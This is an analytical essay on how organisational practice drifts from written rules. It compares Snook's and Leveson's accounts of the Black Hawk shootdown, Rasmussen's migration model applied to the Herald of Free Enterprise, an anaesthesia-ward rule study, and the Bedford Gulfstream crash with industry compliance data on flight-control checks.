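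The command officer misunderstood the F-15 pilots' calls. He testified that for as long as he had been in the operation, pilots investigating an aircraft had asked him for help, and he and the crew had then tried to find out whose it was. He therefore took the F-15 pilots' first calls as the start of another such exchange. He also thought "engaged" meant that the pilots were going down for a look, as he had understood the word when he flew in F-111s.

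Some failures, however, did not come from reasonable trust. The AWACS controllers acknowledged that the Army helicopters had gone months without transmitting the right code for the zone. They knew that another unit was departing from the rule, but they neither corrected it nor warned the fighter pilots. Witnesses at the court-martial gave three reasons: the norm of saying little on the radio, a belief that helicopter pilots should know their own job, and pilots' dislike of being told what to do. *Engineering a Safer World* dismisses these as excuses made by people facing prison. Its best argument is that a problem lasting months could have been solved without using the radio.

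### Leveson's account: constraints and uneven change

Leveson, who works on system safety at MIT, explains the shootdown in terms of safety constraints, which are conditions that must hold for a system to stay safe. The basic constraint was that nobody should fire at a friendly aircraft. She treats the operation as a hierarchy that ran from the Joint Chiefs of Staff down to the pilots. Each level had to give the level below it adequate instructions and get accurate reports back. For each level, she identifies the constraints it had to enforce, the decisions that failed to enforce them, and why those decisions made sense to the people who made them.

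She therefore treats the handover shortcut as a matter for senior officers as well as for the controllers who took it. One of her constraints is that headquarters must monitor daily work to make sure that local adaptations have not moved it beyond safe limits. Headquarters had no formal way of doing this. Its branches also shared information poorly. The coordination center's commander asked on 12 April for permission to fly to Irbil and Salah ad Din, and the operation's commander approved the request the next day. By that evening, the operation's joint intelligence office had an updated schedule that named both towns, but the air staff, who scheduled the fighters, never received it. The Army and Air Force chains of command met only at the operation's commander, and news of the flight that went up one chain was not passed down the other.

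Leveson also uses the term asynchronous evolution for cases in which one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not. The best example is the identification code. *Engineering a Safer World* relates that about two years before the shootdown, someone on the air staff changed the instructions. Every aircraft had used the same Mode I code everywhere, but now each had to switch to another code in the no-fly zone. The daily Air Tasking Order announced the change, but only in the printed version that messengers delivered to the units at Incirlik. The electronic version sent to the Army helicopter base was identical except that it did not mention the second code. This discrepancy lasted at least two years, and according to Snook nobody could remember exactly how or why the change had come about.

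GAO's evidence did not show whether the helicopter crews had ever used the second code, but that history suggests they probably had not. They kept doing what had once been correct after the rule changed, so their practice fails the second test for drift. An investigator who looked only for people gradually abandoning a procedure would misunderstand what happened.

The radios had also changed unevenly. One of the two helicopters carried an outdated version of the fighters' jam-resistant radio, and the other carried the current version. The air staff had refused to supply the codes needed to synchronize the current version because not all the Army's helicopters had it.

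### Where the two accounts compete

Leveson disagrees most sharply with Snook about the radar console that was broken that morning, which Snook treats as the reason the handover did not happen. Because of it, the enroute controller moved from his place beside the zone controller to a spare seat directly behind the senior director, where his supervisor could not see him. Leveson argues that enroute controllers normally kept control of the helicopters anyway. She also argues that this controller could not have told anyone the Black Hawks' true position, wherever he sat, because he thought they were still near the border.

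Her objections are convincing about the handover, but they barely weaken the theory of practical drift. If controllers usually skipped the handover, habit explains its absence without reference to the console. The theory accounts for such a habit better than Snook's own explanation of that morning does.

Leveson also doubts Snook's suggestion that the controllers coordinated badly because they had never trained together. Even experienced controllers and instructors were confused about who was responsible for helicopters, and more team practice would not have resolved that confusion. She thinks it more likely that their superiors had never made the responsibilities clear. Ladkin calls Snook's causal analysis "hopeless" and reports that he and Leveson agreed about it. Her published criticisms are narrower, though, and she describes the handover in nearly the same terms as Snook.

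Snook's theory is better at explaining why the danger lasted so long without anyone acting on it. Loose coupling hid the effects of each shortcut, and success made the shortcuts look sensible. The theory also gives a reason to expect new rules to lapse too. Leveson's account is better at explaining the code and the radios, where the crews had not abandoned anything, and at showing who had the authority to fix the problems. Its weakness is that it defines accidents as failures to enforce safety constraints, so the finding that control was inadequate follows from the definition. Only the details, such as the two versions of the order, are discoveries.

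The accounts can also be used together. Monitoring local adaptations is hard in an operation with hundreds of them. Snook's distinction between loose and tight coupling suggests starting with steps that look useless on ordinary days but that another unit would need when something goes wrong.

### Drift or sailing

Snook asked whether "drift" was the right word, or whether people in such organizations are really sailing, using the wind and current to reach a place they have chosen. The people in Operation Provide Comfort often adapted skillfully. Army crews seldom knew exactly where in the zone they would fly until someone briefed them at Zakhu, so most of their flight plans described them only as "operating in and around" the area. The Army could not have done its job if it had insisted on plans as detailed as those of the Air Force, which organized its missions weeks or months ahead.

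Leveson and colleagues partly support this view. They write that local adaptations made up for inadequate control from above during more than three accident-free years. Calling all such adaptations drift because an accident eventually followed relies on hindsight. But the same adaptations hid the poor coordination from commanders, who might have found out sooner if the crews had been less good at working around it.

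Bisbey draws on teamwork research that defines adaptation as a change that leads to a good outcome for the whole team. She argues that in drift, people change how they work without telling the others. This criterion is useful, but it is too strict for some harmless changes. The head of the F-16 squadron went outside the usual channels to get the helicopters' schedule. This made his pilots safer, and nobody else needed to know, because he hadn't removed anything another unit relied on. The enroute controller's shortcut also made sense at his own console, but it removed a message that the zone controller had reason to expect. It could have been safe only if somebody had told the zone controller that the message would no longer come.

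## The Herald of Free Enterprise and Rasmussen's model of migration

On the evening of 6 March 1987, the British car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with about 540 people on board. The bow doors, which vehicles used to drive on and off, were still open. The captain, David Lewry, could not see them from the bridge. Nobody had told him they were open, and like the zone controller over Iraq, he took silence to mean that nothing was wrong. As the ship gathered speed outside the harbor, water poured onto the car deck, which had no internal walls to hold it back. The ferry capsized within minutes and came to rest on its side in shallow water.

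The UK government's page on the accident, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the death toll as 193. Mr Justice Sheen, who led the official inquiry, had confirmed 188 deaths in his report that September. The inquiry led the government to set up a permanent body for investigating accidents at sea.

### Who closed the doors and who checked them

The assistant bosun, a senior deckhand, had the job of closing the bow doors. After opening them on arrival and doing cleaning and maintenance work, he went to his cabin and slept through the loudspeaker call to departure stations. His supervisor, the bosun, was the last man to leave the car deck. The bosun told the inquiry that his duties had never included closing the doors or making sure someone else was there to do it.

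An instruction of July 1984 required the officer loading the main car deck to make sure the doors were secure when the ship left port. The inquiry found that officers regularly disregarded it. They had come to read it as requiring only that somebody be at the controls, ready to close the doors. On 6 March the chief officer, who was in charge of loading, thought he saw the assistant bosun walking toward the controls, and he left for the bridge.

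Closing the doors took less than three minutes, so he could have waited. But the officers always felt pressure to leave the berth as soon as loading finished. In August 1986, the company's operations manager at Zeebrugge had told his staff in a memo to get fully loaded ships away 15 minutes early and to put pressure on the first officer if he was slow. A senior manager told the inquiry that the memo was only meant to motivate people. The company's written procedures added to the pressure by requiring the officer of the watch or the captain to be on the bridge about 15 minutes before sailing. In 1982, a captain on another of the company's ships had warned management that this was impractical, because the officers were busy loading until the ship left.

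On the bridge, Lewry did not ask about the doors and the chief officer did not mention them. The company's standing orders told heads of department to report anything that would make their part of the ship unready for sea. If the captain heard nothing, he was to assume that the ship was ready. Over northern Iraq, silence became misleading because controllers did not hand over helicopters, but on the *Herald* the problem was in the orders themselves. Even if everyone on board had obeyed them, Lewry could not have known whether the assistant bosun had closed the doors or was asleep.

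The case clearly meets the fourth test for drift, because Lewry relied on a check that the loading officers no longer carried out in full. The second test is harder to apply, because the inquiry established what the practice had become but not the steps that led to it. The third test gives a mixed result. Lewry had seen no sign of trouble, but the company's ships had gone to sea with bow or stern doors open at least five times before. Managers knew about some of these incidents and had not told the other captains. Lewry testified that he would have required a report on the doors if he had known.

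Managers had also turned down a simple remedy, indicator lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed. The captain of a sister ship that had once sailed with its doors open asked for the lights in 1985, and one manager wrote on the request, "Nice but don't we already pay someone!" The company fitted them within days of the disaster.

### Savings in separate departments

Jens Rasmussen used this accident to explain how people can bring a disaster closer while each does a normal day's work. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) includes a causal tree that links decisions made at different times by people in and around the shipping company. The branches start in six areas: ship design, harbor design, cargo, passengers, scheduling and ship operation.

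One set of branches leads to a less stable ship and includes the designers' stability analysis, equipment added by the shipyard, routinely overweight trucks and sailings with too many passengers. Another set leads to the open doors through time pressure, standing orders, the crew's working patterns and their rules of thumb for leaving port. A third branch starts with the company's decision to move the *Herald* to the Zeebrugge route, where the berth differed from the one at Calais and the crew had to dock differently.

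The inquiry's evidence shows how two of these branches combined. At high tide the ramp at Zeebrugge could not reach the ferry's upper car deck, so the crew pumped water into tanks near the bow to lower it. Emptying the tanks took a long time, and the ship sailed with her bow still low, which brought the open doorway closer to the sea. The company had rejected a more powerful pump, estimated at £25,000, as too expensive. It also assigned one fewer deck officer to this route than to the Calais route, because the crossing was longer. A low bow was fairly harmless with the doors closed, and a smaller crew could manage if no one had to be in two places at once. A manager would have needed to know about both savings, and about what the loading officers were doing, to judge either one properly.

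Rasmussen argues that managers busy with daily work very likely won't see this whole picture, although an investigator can easily draw it afterwards. His tree also includes possibilities that played no part in this accident. For example, the branch for excess passengers reflects complaints from captains in the fleet, but the *Herald* was within her passenger limit that evening. The tree is best read as an account of how the company's ships had become vulnerable, and only partly as an explanation of one capsizing.

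Rasmussen also claims that if an extra safeguard had removed the immediate cause, another cause would very likely have set off the accident at another time. This is a convincing warning against blaming the assistant bosun who slept, but the prediction is too strong for the *Herald*. A light on the bridge would have revealed open doors whether he was asleep, ill or struggling with a jammed door.

The same commercial pressure can affect the people who are supposed to set the limits. *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen and Svedung, 2000) maps conflicts in the shipping industry, using studies of tankers and car ferries. When business was poor in the 1980s, competition weakened insurers and national shipping authorities as a check on owners. Owners also influenced the classification societies, private bodies that set technical standards for ships and inspect them. The owners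 and these societies worked together and did not keep lawmakers adequately informed.

### Three boundaries and two pressures

Rasmussen rejects the written procedure as a standard for judging how people work. Instructors often write a rule for one task as though the worker had nothing else to do at the same time. He notes that civil servants sometimes strike by working strictly to the rules.

His alternative is to ask what limits people's choices and what pushes them in one direction. His model treats all the possible ways of doing a job as points on a map, with three boundaries around the area where work can continue:

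- Beyond the boundary of economic failure, the organization cannot afford to operate.
- Beyond the boundary of unacceptable workload, people cannot keep up with the work.
- Beyond the boundary of acceptable performance, people can lose control of the work. If they cannot reverse the mistake, there may be an accident.

Managers ask for efficiency to avoid economic failure, and workers look for easier methods to avoid overload. Both pressures tend to move work toward the third boundary. For example, a ferry saves money by leaving early, and an officer who goes straight to the bridge doesn't have to wait.

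Work also varies from day to day because people face different conditions and try different methods. Rasmussen compares this variation to the random "Brownian movements" of gas molecules. It lets people discover cheaper or easier methods, which they tend to keep. Practice can therefore migrate toward the boundary without anyone planning it. Rasmussen hoped to understand organizations through their boundaries and pressures without listing every error, much as a physicist can predict how a gas will behave from its pressure and temperature without following each molecule.

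Richard Cook, a physician, and Rasmussen later applied the model to hospitals in *Going Solid* (2005). They call an organization's current position on the map its operating point. They describe the model as descriptive, meaning that it does not prescribe where an organization should work. They define stability by how much the operating point moves, so a hospital whose practice varies little can be stable while working close to the boundary. René Amalberti, a French safety researcher, extended the model to describe how violations become a normal part of work.

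The evidence for migration is weaker than Rasmussen's clear model makes it seem. He bases the model on court reports from the *Herald*, the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, and explosions or leaks at the Flixborough and Bhopal chemical plants. He attributes all four to cost pressure in an aggressive, competitive environment. That description doesn't fit Chernobyl well, because it was a state power station in the Soviet Union, though its staff may have been under other kinds of pressure. All four cases also ended in disaster, like most cases used as evidence about drift.

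### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show how the parts of the model interact. Suppose that a team's work starts 100 units from the boundary of acceptable performance, and that pressure moves it 2 units closer each month. It will arrive after about 50 months. After t months the remaining distance is:

distance = 100 − 2t

Daily variation means the team could cross the boundary sooner. If the work on any day can be up to 10 units closer to the boundary than the average, the team could first cross it after 45 months, when the average is still 10 units away. An investigator would probably concentrate on what was unusual about that day, but the same variation in the first month would have left the team at least 88 units from the boundary.

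Suppose that after 25 months, when 50 units remain, managers run a safety campaign that restores 20 units. The work is then 70 units from the boundary and still moving toward it at 2 units a month, so the average reaches the boundary at month 60, 10 months later than without the campaign. If managers had instead halved the pressure at month 25, the remaining 50 units would have lasted until month 75. To hold the team's position with campaigns alone, managers would have to restore 20 units every 10 months indefinitely.

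Rasmussen treats campaigns as this kind of opposing push, which he calls a counter gradient. He thinks the struggle for a good safety culture can never end, because it works only while it keeps countering the pressures of the job. For a few weeks, a poster about bow doors might make officers wait on the car deck, but they would still be under pressure to sail early once they stopped noticing it.

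Another possible remedy is to move the boundary farther away with better equipment. But people may use the extra margin to work faster, as drivers may do with anti-lock brakes. The new design may also leave less room for recovery once someone crosses the boundary, which could make the work more dangerous than before.

Rasmussen favors identifying the boundaries, making them visible to the people doing the work, and letting those people practice working near them. He suggests that working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding a very large margin that pressure will wear away unpredictably. The indicator lights on the ferries made one boundary visible. They did not reduce the pressure to leave early, but they let the captain see whether it was safe to do so.

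Most safety boundaries are harder to see than an open bow door. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) examines how to measure drift in software systems, where useful measurements such as effort and remaining margin are often shares of a total, so when one share rises, the rest must fall. If engineers spend 20 of their 100 weekly hours on safety checks, and the team then takes on 100 weekly hours of other work with new staff, the share spent on checks falls from 20 to 10 percent, although the engineers check as much as before. Whether the margin has shrunk depends on whether the new work also needs checking. Krasnovsky warns that standard anomaly detection methods can confuse a safe trade-off of this kind with growing risk. Software also changes so often that a fixed model of it may be out of date before a rare failure occurs.

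### Why defence in depth hides lost margin

Defence in depth means using several independent safeguards against one hazard, so the failure of one usually has no visible effect. The *Herald* had something like this on paper. The assistant bosun closed the doors, the loading officer made sure they were secure, and the captain could expect to hear about any problem. As long as the assistant bosun was reliable, the loading officer saw the same result whether he left early or stayed to check.

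Rasmussen concludes that one person's safety boundary depends on what others do with the remaining safeguards. Leaving the car deck early was fairly safe if somebody else was sure to close the doors, but very dangerous otherwise. The loading officer could cross this boundary without changing his own behavior, because a colleague had fallen asleep. Rasmussen therefore expects safeguards in such systems to degenerate over time where cost pressure dominates.

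A second invented example shows how little the people involved might notice. A ferry sails 1,000 times a year. The crewman responsible for the doors forgets them on 1 sailing in 100, and each of two later checks misses 1 open door in 100. If the failures are independent, the ferry leaves with open doors on 1 sailing in a million, or about once in 1,000 years:

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

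If the second check lapses, the rate becomes 1 in 10,000 sailings, or about once in 10 years. The risk is 100 times greater, but in roughly nine years out of ten nothing will reveal it. If the first check lapses as well, the ferry will leave with open doors about 10 times a year.

These figures also suggest why the second check would lapse first. The first check catches an open door about 10 times a year, so the people who do it know what it is for. The second catches one about every 10 years. An officer might do the second check for his entire posting without finding an open door, and he could reasonably conclude that he was wasting his time.

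The calculation probably overstates safety, because the safeguards on a ship are seldom independent. Rasmussen notes that the decision makers are all likely to be under the same competitive stress. On a late sailing, that shared pressure may lead the crewman to hurry, the loading officer to leave early and the captain not to ask questions.

### A simulation of the model

Bradley Morrison and Robert Wears turned Rasmussen's model into a computer simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, which they presented at a conference in 2017 and published online in the journal *Cognition, Technology and Work* in 2021. They used system dynamics, a method for calculating how quantities that influence one another build up or run down over time. To simplify the simulation, they combined the economic and workload boundaries into one, so that a general pressure for better performance pushes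 work toward the safety boundary.

Organizations usually try to stop at a limit that people believe is acceptable, some distance before the point where accidents happen. The simulation's most interesting addition is that pressure for performance can shift this limit as well as the work itself, until the organization is "flirting with the margin" and runs a very high risk of disaster. Suppose the team in the invented example has a rule to stay at least 30 units from the boundary, and cuts this reserve by 5 units after each year without an accident. After six years the reserve is gone, even though the team has respected its own limit every year. An auditor who compared the team's work with its current rule would find no violation.

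In a variety of scenarios, the simulation reproduced the behavior that Rasmussen and others had described. This is useful because a verbal theory can have unnoticed gaps in its logic. The simulation shows that these pressures could produce the drift, but not that they did so at a particular company. Morrison and Wears built Rasmussen's assumptions into the model, so its agreement with his description is not independent evidence that he was right.

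They also used the simulation to look for ways to make such a system safer. The drifting limit suggests that people who relax a limit because nothing has gone wrong need a basis for the limit other than the accident record, such as a calculation of how much water a ship can take on before it loses stability.

### Dekker's drift into failure

Sidney Dekker developed Rasmussen's idea further as "drift into failure", in which scarcity and competition slowly move a whole operation toward the edge of its safe limits. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* notes that Dekker has compared this with Rasmussen's migration and with the sociologist Barry Turner's idea that disasters incubate for a long time. Dekker puts more emphasis on complexity and on technology that nobody fully understands. In such a system, a small early decision can have large effects years later that the people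 who made it could not reasonably have foreseen.

He argues that regulators and safety departments drift too. One of his examples is the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 in January 2000, which killed all 88 people on board. A nut on the large screw that adjusts the tail had worn out for lack of grease. Mechanics originally greased the screw on this family of aircraft about every 300 flight hours. The regulator accepted a series of extensions, and by the time of the crash the interval had grown to about 2,550 hours. Each extension looked modest compared with the one before it, and the aircraft kept flying safely.

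In that example the written rule changed along with the practice. A mechanic who greased the screw at the latest approved interval was following the procedure, so the longer interval is not practical drift in Snook's sense. Dekker's term is broader and covers a danger that comparing practice with procedure would miss. Because the term is so broad, Dekker's own warning about looking for departures after an accident also applies to it.

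### Pressure and lost coordination

Rasmussen and Snook both describe sensible local decisions that together cause a disaster, but they explain different parts of the process. Rasmussen explains why practice moves in a dangerous direction. His model would apply even to a single fisherman who goes out in slightly worse weather each year because he needs the money. Snook's four stages explain how units lose the ability to predict each other, which cannot happen to someone who works alone. It could happen under very little pressure if one unit made a harmless improvement and forgot to tell another.

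Rasmussen recognizes the coordination problem, since he says that managers in one department cannot see the safeguards that depend on another. But he says less about what managers believe when they cannot see those safeguards. Lewry lacked information about the bow doors, and the standing orders had given him a reason to think that he had it.

The two explanations lead to different remedies, and neither would have solved the whole problem on the *Herald*. If the company had stopped demanding early departures and hired another officer, the loading officer would have had less reason to leave the car deck, but the captain still could not have told from silence whether the doors were closed. If the company had required a spoken report that the doors were closed, the captain would have had better information, but an officer in a hurry might eventually have started giving the report without looking.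 The indicator lights were a better way to inform the captain because they did not depend on an officer having time to check.

Pressure can also tighten the coupling between units, which connects the two theories more closely. The title of *Going Solid* comes from nuclear power operators' slang for a boiler that is completely full of water, with no steam to cushion changes in pressure. Cook and Rasmussen compare this to a hospital in which every bed is full. On an ordinary day, a surgical ward and an intensive care unit can plan their work more or less separately. When there are no spare beds, the surgeons cannot operate until intensive care has moved a patient out, which it cannot do until another ward has discharged someone. A manager who cuts empty beds to save money may therefore turn loosely coupled wards into tightly coupled ones without changing the procedures their staff use to coordinate.

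## Two rules measured in ordinary work: an anaesthesia ward and business-jet crews

Almost all the evidence about the shootdown and the ferry disaster comes from people who already knew the outcome. Dekker's objection that anyone who looks for broken rules after an accident will find some applies to both cases. Safe ferry crossings don't prompt inquiries, so nobody knows how many other crews took the same shortcuts without harm.

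Hindsight also affects which rules investigators examine. The Airspace Control Order for northern Iraq filled two volumes, and the investigators concentrated on the few rules that could have kept the fighters from shooting at the helicopters. If two transport planes had collided instead, the investigators would have examined other rules and perhaps found as many lapses. A researcher can avoid both problems by choosing a rule and recording whether people follow it before anyone knows the outcome.

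### A new rule on an anaesthesia ward

Researchers did this between January 2004 and January 2005 at the Percy military teaching hospital in France, where about 4,000 patients a year had an anaesthetic. French law already required an anaesthetist to see each patient at least two days before surgery and again the day before. The ward's chief anaesthetist added a rule that, on the day before the operation, the doctor had to write in the patient's file which drugs would put the patient to sleep, how the team would keep the patient asleep, and how it would keep the airway open, for example with a tube or a mask.

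The doctor who visited the patient might not be the one in the operating room the next day, so the rule was supposed to let the second doctor know what the first had planned.

Everyone on the ward signed the new rule. Two of the anaesthetists were running the study, and the rest of the staff did not know anyone was monitoring them. The investigators gave no feedback or reminders. They checked the files of 717 patients who had general anaesthesia, in four periods of two or three weeks: before the rule began, immediately afterwards, and six and twelve months later.

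Before the rule, doctors recorded an average of 62% of the required items. They named the drugs for putting the patient to sleep in 70 to 80% of files, but gave the other details in fewer than half. In the first two weeks of the rule, the average rose to 78%. It was slightly lower at six months, though the difference could have been chance. Between six and twelve months, the average fell almost to its starting level.

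No accident prompted this study, and the investigators had set the rule and the counting method in advance. The result is therefore good evidence that practice can return to an old habit within a year while the written rule stays the same. It is weaker evidence of how practice changed between the measurements, because nobody checked the files during those months.

### Why the rule faded

The investigators suggested five causes, partly from the files and partly from interviews after they had told the staff about the study.

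- The rule rested on expert judgment without strong evidence that it helped patients, and skipping it caused no visible harm. Staff saw it as one more task on a long list.
- Pressure of work was greatest on Sundays, when one anaesthetist had to visit everyone due for surgery on Monday and also deal with emergencies. By twelve months, compliance was significantly lower for Monday's patients.
- Unscheduled operations seemed like exceptions. The rule was not meant for true emergencies, but doctors could have followed it in many of the other cases where they didn't.
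- Routine cases got less attention. Doctors complied more often for the first operation of the day, which was usually the most complex, than for later ones.
- Individual doctors set examples. A senior anaesthetist who had followed the rule at first stopped doing so, and others may have copied him.

One Sunday, an anaesthetist refused to come back to see a patient who had arrived late and was not in critical condition. The staff discussed it and became convinced that the rule caused problems and was not absolutely necessary. The investigators thought the episode had probably affected every doctor on the ward.

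The files support the causes involving Sundays, unscheduled operations and routine cases fairly well. The influence of senior colleagues is harder to establish because the investigators tracked only four doctors individually. Three improved when the rule began, and one of them was still doing very well a year later. The fourth had never complied much and admitted that he had not seen the point. If two doctors lapsed in the same six months, one may have followed the other, or both may have grown tired of the paperwork.

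The chief anaesthetist, who had written the rule, ran the ward throughout the year and had the staff's great respect. The staff all knew the rule and occasionally mentioned it over coffee. But the chief never reinforced it at an official briefing or spoke to anyone about the falling compliance. Compliance with a written rule can therefore fall even when the person who introduced it is available every day to explain it. The study had no comparison ward where a chief reminded staff of the rule, so it cannot show that reminders would have kept compliance from falling.

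The rule also seems to have produced little of the intended coordination. One doctor explained that nurses wanted to prepare drugs for the next patient in advance, but the file arrived only with the patient, so the nurse prepared a standard set and the team used it. Another doctor said he could not simply follow the instructions of the colleague who had made the visit, because he had to make his own judgments. An incomplete record could mislead only the people who relied on it, who may have been few.

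The ward probably fails the fourth of the four tests for drift, which may be why none of the recorded adverse events was related to the rule. This also limits what the study can show about rules that are more dangerous to break. So does the study's size, since it covered one ward with nine anaesthetists, one of whom was away.

### Amalberti's account of migration

The Percy investigators used their results to test a model of how rule-breaking spreads. Amalberti, Vincent and colleagues developed the model in *Violations and migrations in health care* (2006) from Rasmussen's idea that work migrates toward the boundary of safe performance. They define a violation as a deliberate deviation from standard procedure and describe three phases: people begin to deviate, the deviation becomes a stable practice, and it then either recedes or grows until it harms someone.

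Most violations never lead to harm. Amalberti and colleagues point out that violations often improve performance and make people happier at work, so managers tolerate or even encourage them. They also argue that frequent violations can be a sign of a very safe system, since people can only violate rules that exist. An organization that adds a rule after every incident gives its staff more rules to break. Their proposed remedies depend on the phase and include relaxing some constraints, getting colleagues to correct each other, and restraining the few individuals who become dangerous.

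The model predicts that compliance with a new rule will start to erode soon after the rule begins to slow people down, especially when the managers who imposed it also ask for better performance. Because the system has wide safety margins, people will not see the deviations as dangerous. Each person who cuts a corner then makes it easier for the next person to do the same.

The investigators concluded that their study had confirmed these predictions, but the results fit the predictions less closely than that suggests. Compliance had barely changed after six months, and the investigators did not describe any manager asking for faster work at the expense of the rule. They suggested instead that the senior anaesthetist who stopped making Sunday visits may have filled the manager's role. A simpler explanation, that people make an effort for a new rule and then lose interest, would predict much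 the same curve.

They advised thinking twice before introducing a rule that staff do not consider a priority. They feared that people who get used to ignoring rules that are merely nice to follow may begin to ignore the ones they need to follow. That is plausible, but they measured only one minor rule, so they could not observe whether the habit spread to others.

### The crash at Bedford

The rule that pilots must check that the controls can move is of the more important kind. On 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet failed to take off from an airport at Bedford, Massachusetts, ran off the end of the runway into a ravine and caught fire. Both pilots, a flight attendant and four passengers died. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the crash to a lock on the controls that the pilots had left on (*Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff*, 2015).

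The gust lock holds a parked airplane's control surfaces still so that wind cannot damage them. The pilots should have released it before starting the engines, but they did not. They also skipped the check required after engine start, which was to move the elevators, ailerons and rudder as far as they would go in each direction. That check would have shown at once that the lock was on.

During the takeoff run, the pilot flying could not push the throttles fully forward. He switched on the automatic throttle, which gained some extra power, and kept going. When he tried to lift the nose, the controls would not move. He said seven times that the lock was on. One of the pilots apparently tried to free it by cutting the hydraulic pressure, which works on a parked or slowly taxiing airplane but probably not at takeoff speed. They could have stopped on the pavement if they had begun within about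 11 seconds of his first remark, but they waited longer.

The airplane's recorder also held data from the previous 175 takeoffs, all by the same two pilots over nine months. They had made a complete check of the controls before two of these takeoffs and a partial check before 16. Before the other 157, they had not moved any of the three controls through its full range. The NTSB's summary is that the crew omitted a complete check before 98% of the takeoffs.

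The recorder stored these movements before anyone had a reason to look for them, so the evidence does not depend on witnesses' memories after the crash. It also covers 175 departures that ended safely. Hindsight still influenced which rule the investigators measured, because they counted control checks only after learning that a check would have prevented the accident.

Both pilots had thousands of hours of experience and had passed a refresher course the previous September. They worked for a company with one airplane and three employees. The pilot in the other seat that evening was the chief pilot, whose job included making sure the crew followed procedures. Under the company's manual, pilots had to complete every checklist and could be dismissed for willfully disregarding procedures.

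The company had also passed two voluntary safety audits. The 2012 auditor accepted that it had suitable checklists and that instructors verified their use once a year in a simulator. No flights were scheduled during the audit, so the auditor did not watch one. The NTSB doubts that watching a flight would have revealed the full extent of the problem, since pilots may behave differently with an auditor on board. Data from the recorder could have revealed it, but the company had no program for reviewing flight data.

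### One crew's habit and the four tests

The NTSB attributes the habit partly to "procedural drift", a term it takes from Dekker for a growing mismatch between written guidance and what people do. Pilots who repeat a check for years without finding a problem may come to think it unimportant and skip it. The agency thinks small operators are more exposed to this than airlines, whose pilots often fly with someone they have just met and so need a standard way of working. These two pilots had flown together for all of the airplane's hours in 2014 and most of those in 2013, and their habits could change together without either noticing.

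Over northern Iraq, frequent changes of personnel seemed to make drift harder to notice, perhaps because instructors taught each new AWACS crew the local practice. Airline pilots who meet for the first time, by contrast, have the written procedure in common.

The Bedford crew clearly meets the third test for drift, because the pilots left out the complete control check before 173 earlier takeoffs and nothing went wrong to alarm them. The second test is whether practice moved away from the rule in steps. A pilot who had flown with one of the two several years earlier remembered him making a complete check before every flight, though without reading out the checklist. This suggests that he later changed his practice, but the habit of skipping the complete check was already established when the recordings began, and nobody knows how it formed.

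The other two tests concern people who rely on the rule, and the result depends on how broadly we count them. The two pilots worked as one unit, and nobody in another room had to plan work around their check the way the school cook planned lunch around the allergy list. A broader count could include the auditors, who had certified the company, and the owners, who had a manual that required the checks. The NTSB also warns that designers and regulators treat checklists as a defense, and may need to revise their assumptions if crews follow checklists much less often than everyone believes.

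The airplane's second safeguard was weaker than its designers intended. While the gust lock was on, a mechanical stop was supposed to limit the throttle levers to about 6 degrees of movement, too little for the airplane to gain much speed. On nine other G-IVs that investigators tested, the levers moved between 18 and 24 degrees. Gulfstream had used a review of drawings to show that the design met the rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had approved this method, and nobody had tested whether the stop worked.

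Each safeguard could hide the weakness of the other. As long as pilots released the lock or checked the controls, nobody would discover that the stop was in the wrong place. If the stop had worked, the crew's habit would probably have caused an embarrassing delay on the runway instead of deaths. No evidence shows that the pilots skipped the check because they trusted the stop, and they may not have thought about the stop at all.

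If the tests are read strictly, the Bedford habit fails the first and fourth, and is better described as migration in Rasmussen's sense than as practical drift in Snook's. On a broad reading, the auditors and designers count as the other units, and they falsely believed that crews checked the controls.

### Why 175 safe flights prove little

An invented figure shows how weak the crew's own experience was as evidence. Suppose that the controls are locked at the time for the check on 1 flight in 5,000, for whatever reason, and that each flight is independent of the others. The chance that a crew could make 175 takeoffs and never meet locked controls is:

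(1 − 1/5,000)^175 ≈ 0.97

The pilots would therefore have had about a 97% chance of seeing no trouble. They made 175 takeoffs in nine months, and at that pace they would meet locked controls about once in 21 years on average.

If the true rate were instead ten times lower, at 1 flight in 50,000, the chance of 175 flights without trouble would be about 99.7%. The crew would have had almost the same experience at either rate, so it could hardly help them judge which was true. People who skip a check for a rare hazard see how much time skipping it saves but learn very little about the risk.

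Assuming that flights are independent makes the crew's practice look safer than it may have been. Pilots who stop using checklists may forget to release the lock more often, because releasing it is on a checklist too. At Bedford, working without checklists removed both the step for releasing the lock and the check that should have caught the omission.

### The rest of the industry

The NTSB suggested this crew might not have been unusual, but found no figures on how often business pilots omitted the check. It asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a trade body, to find out. The NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft of more than 30 types between 2013 and 2015. A check counted as complete only if the crew moved every required control surface fully in both directions.

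| Check before takeoff | Flights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Partial | 22,458 | 15.62% |
| None | 2,923 | 2.03% |
| Partial or none | 25,381 | 17.66% |

Almost all these flights presumably took off and landed normally, which supports Dekker's point that departures from procedure also precede safe outcomes. At the invented rate of 1 in 5,000, crews would have met locked controls less than once, on average, in the 2,923 flights they began without any check. Even a database this large might therefore contain no accident to suggest that the check matters.

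*Bad Habits* (Werfelman, 2016), a magazine article about the study, states in its subtitle that nearly one-fifth of business pilots "habitually neglected" the checks. The study counted flights, though, so its totals do not show how many pilots were involved. Each aircraft made about 380 flights on average, so eight or nine aircraft could account for all the flights with no check if their crews behaved like the one at Bedford. The total would be the same if every crew in the study forgot the check about once in 50 flights. A safety manager would want to respond differently to a few crews abandoning the rule than to many crews sometimes lapsing.

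The study's figures come from flight-data monitoring programs, which only 1% of business operators had. These operators may have been more careful than the rest, in which case the true rate would be higher. But the project team noticed that manufacturers described the check differently, so some crews who made a partial check may have thought it was complete.

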